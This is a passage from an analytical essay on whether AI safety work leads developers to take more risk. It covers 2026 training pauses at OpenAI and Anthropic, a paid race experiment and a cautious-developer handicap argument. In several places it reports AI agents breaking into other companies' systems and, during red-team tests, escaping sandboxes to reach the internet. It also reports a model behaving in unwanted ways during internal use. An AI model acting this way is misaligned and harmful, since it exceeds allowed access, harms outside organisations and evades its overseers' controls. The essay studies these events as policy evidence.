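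Safety researchers who work inside the companies reply that they change what the companies build. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its own researchers had raised concerns. Outside researchers would have had little chance to study an unreleased model. The case shows that inside work can stop a release, but not how often it does, and it does not rule out that the same researchers make other releases easier to defend.

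### The decisions of 2026

When Trammell published his model, he agreed that danger was not slowing developers much, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work for safety reasons. For each decision, better safety may have allowed developers to build more capable systems, poor safety may have stopped work, or competition may have mattered more than either.

| Decision in 2026 | Reason given | Most likely explanation |
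|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if safeguards are inadequate | It would not pause without a significant lead over competitors | Competition |
| By July: OpenAI suspends internal access to a model, then restores it | The model misbehaved, and the company then strengthened its safeguards | Poor safety stopped work and better safety restarted it |
| August: OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | A break-in by its agents, and signs that a new model was dangerous | Poor safety stopped work |
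| September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber features | The restrictions limit dangerous uses | Better safety allowed more capability |
| September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, then resumes on 1 October | A model had reached the internet, and the company then tightened security | Poor safety stopped work and better safety restarted it |
| September: OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Poor safety stopped a release |
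| November: Anthropic delays training its next model | A higher standard of safety, with no particular incident | Caution, within limits set by competition |

The July case is the simplest. During limited internal use, an OpenAI model built to work by itself for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

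OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause. In July, the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Early signs also suggested that the forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a level of cyber capability at which OpenAI's rules require special precautions. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

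OpenAI confirmed in its September post *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical. Within days, it released a version of the model that refuses advanced cyber requests. This is the clearest case of safeguards allowing a more capable product to reach the public, because OpenAI would have found it much harder to justify releasing the model without them.

Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company said it would resume once it was confident it had added safeguards. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from closed test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used, then resumed training.

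These cases fit the first half of the theory of risk compensation, in which a developer holds back because of danger and holds back less when safeguards improve. They do not show that the developer then took more risk overall. Suppose new safeguards halve the chance that a training run ends in an escape. If the company does the planned number of runs, the expected number of escapes halves. If it does three times as many because of the safeguards, the expected number of escapes rises by half. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell which happened.

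The answer also depends on what OpenAI would have done without the new safeguards. If commercial pressure would have ended the pause after 30 days anyway, the safeguards allowed 19 extra days of training and made all later training safer. If the company would have stayed paused for years, the safeguards would be a partial cause of any harm from the training it did in those years.

Competition best explains Anthropic's change of policy in February, because the new policy made pausing depend on the company's lead over its rivals. Competition may also explain the limits of what Anthropic did in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a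 newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals.

Amodei wants a slowdown but called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. He also proposed blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This rule, like a ceiling on monthly risk, would build risk compensation into policy, because a developer that improved safety could be allowed to build more capable AI.

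### A race between paid players

The only direct experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose main analysis covers 338 people recruited online. They played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last.

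The player in front at the end won a bonus worth £2, shared in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was:

setback risk = maximum risk × share of unsafe choices

Each group faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A lower maximum resembles better safety technology, because it makes the same unsafe choice less dangerous. The last column below applies the formula to each group's average.

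| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Setback risk for a winner who played like the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 50.8% |

Players chose unsafe development more often when the maximum risk was 10% than when it was 60%, as risk compensation predicts. If the 10% group had made unsafe choices only as often as the 60% group, their setback risk would have been 5.6% instead of 6.4%. Their extra unsafe choices cancelled only about 3% of the gain in safety.

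Even this small effect is uncertain. The researchers originally planned to compare only the 60% and 90% groups, which behaved almost identically. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

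The game also gave players little room to go faster when safety improved, since nobody could move more than 1.5 steps a round, whereas AI developers can keep building more capable systems. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, but an AI disaster would hurt many other people, so a developer has less reason to be cautious than a player did.

The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more than the level of risk. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it cannot prove that one player's choice caused the other's. If real developers respond in the same way, one developer's caution could also spread. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests that this effect is limited, because rivals slow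 down only partly when a single company holds back.

### Does safety research handicap careful developers?

An argument posted online in 2026 raises a similar worry for a different reason. Because companies can ignore safety research unless governments enforce it, the argument goes, careful companies adopt new precautions and slow down while reckless ones carry on. The reckless companies then pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, so a less careful company ends up with the most advanced AI.

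In this argument the careful developer becomes slower, not bolder, and the danger comes from whoever overtakes it.

Suppose the leading company will be either a careful one, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, or a reckless one, with a 20% risk. If the careful company has a 60% chance of leading, the overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. New research then cuts the careful company's risk to 3% but slows it down. If its chance of leading falls to 40%, the overall risk rises to 13.2%. The research reduces the overall risk only if the careful company's chance of leading stays above about 53%.

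The author thought the weakest premise was that careful companies develop AI more slowly. OpenAI's extra computing costs and Anthropic's delay support it, but the history of feedback training is evidence against it, because a method that began as safety research helped the company that adopted it first. Whether caution slows a company therefore depends largely on the type of safety work, and precautions that only add costs are the most likely to handicap it.

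A company can also be reckless at one time and careful at another. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then paused training twice in two months. The author proposed putting more effort into policy, so that every company has to meet the same standards. Common standards would remove most of the handicap of being careful within any country that enforced them, but competitors abroad could still move ahead.

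### When safety work makes developers more cautious

The reply that developers hold back too little for risk compensation to matter is still partly convincing. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. These are short interruptions for companies that kept improving their models throughout the year. If danger delays developers by only a few weeks, making their systems safer cannot save them much more time than that. But the reply will weaken if the delays grow longer, because a company that has stopped for a year would gain much more from a safeguard that lets it start again.

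Safety work can also make developers more cautious by showing that a system is dangerous. Evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities contributed to the August slowdown, and OpenAI suspended access to its long-running model because of what it saw in monitored use. Without such work, OpenAI would probably have held back less.

Tests have their own dangers, however. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its cyber capabilities, and that Meta's Muse hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. Good results can also make a developer overconfident. The tests before OpenAI resumed training found many weaknesses, but they also gave the company evidence that its monitoring worked, which made it easier to resume.

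A test is more likely to restrain a developer if someone outside the company can judge the result. Amodei said Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the decision to the company. But in October Anthropic agreed to let METR independently evaluate its models and safety practices, so outsiders may be able to judge whether its safeguards have improved enough to justify going ahead.
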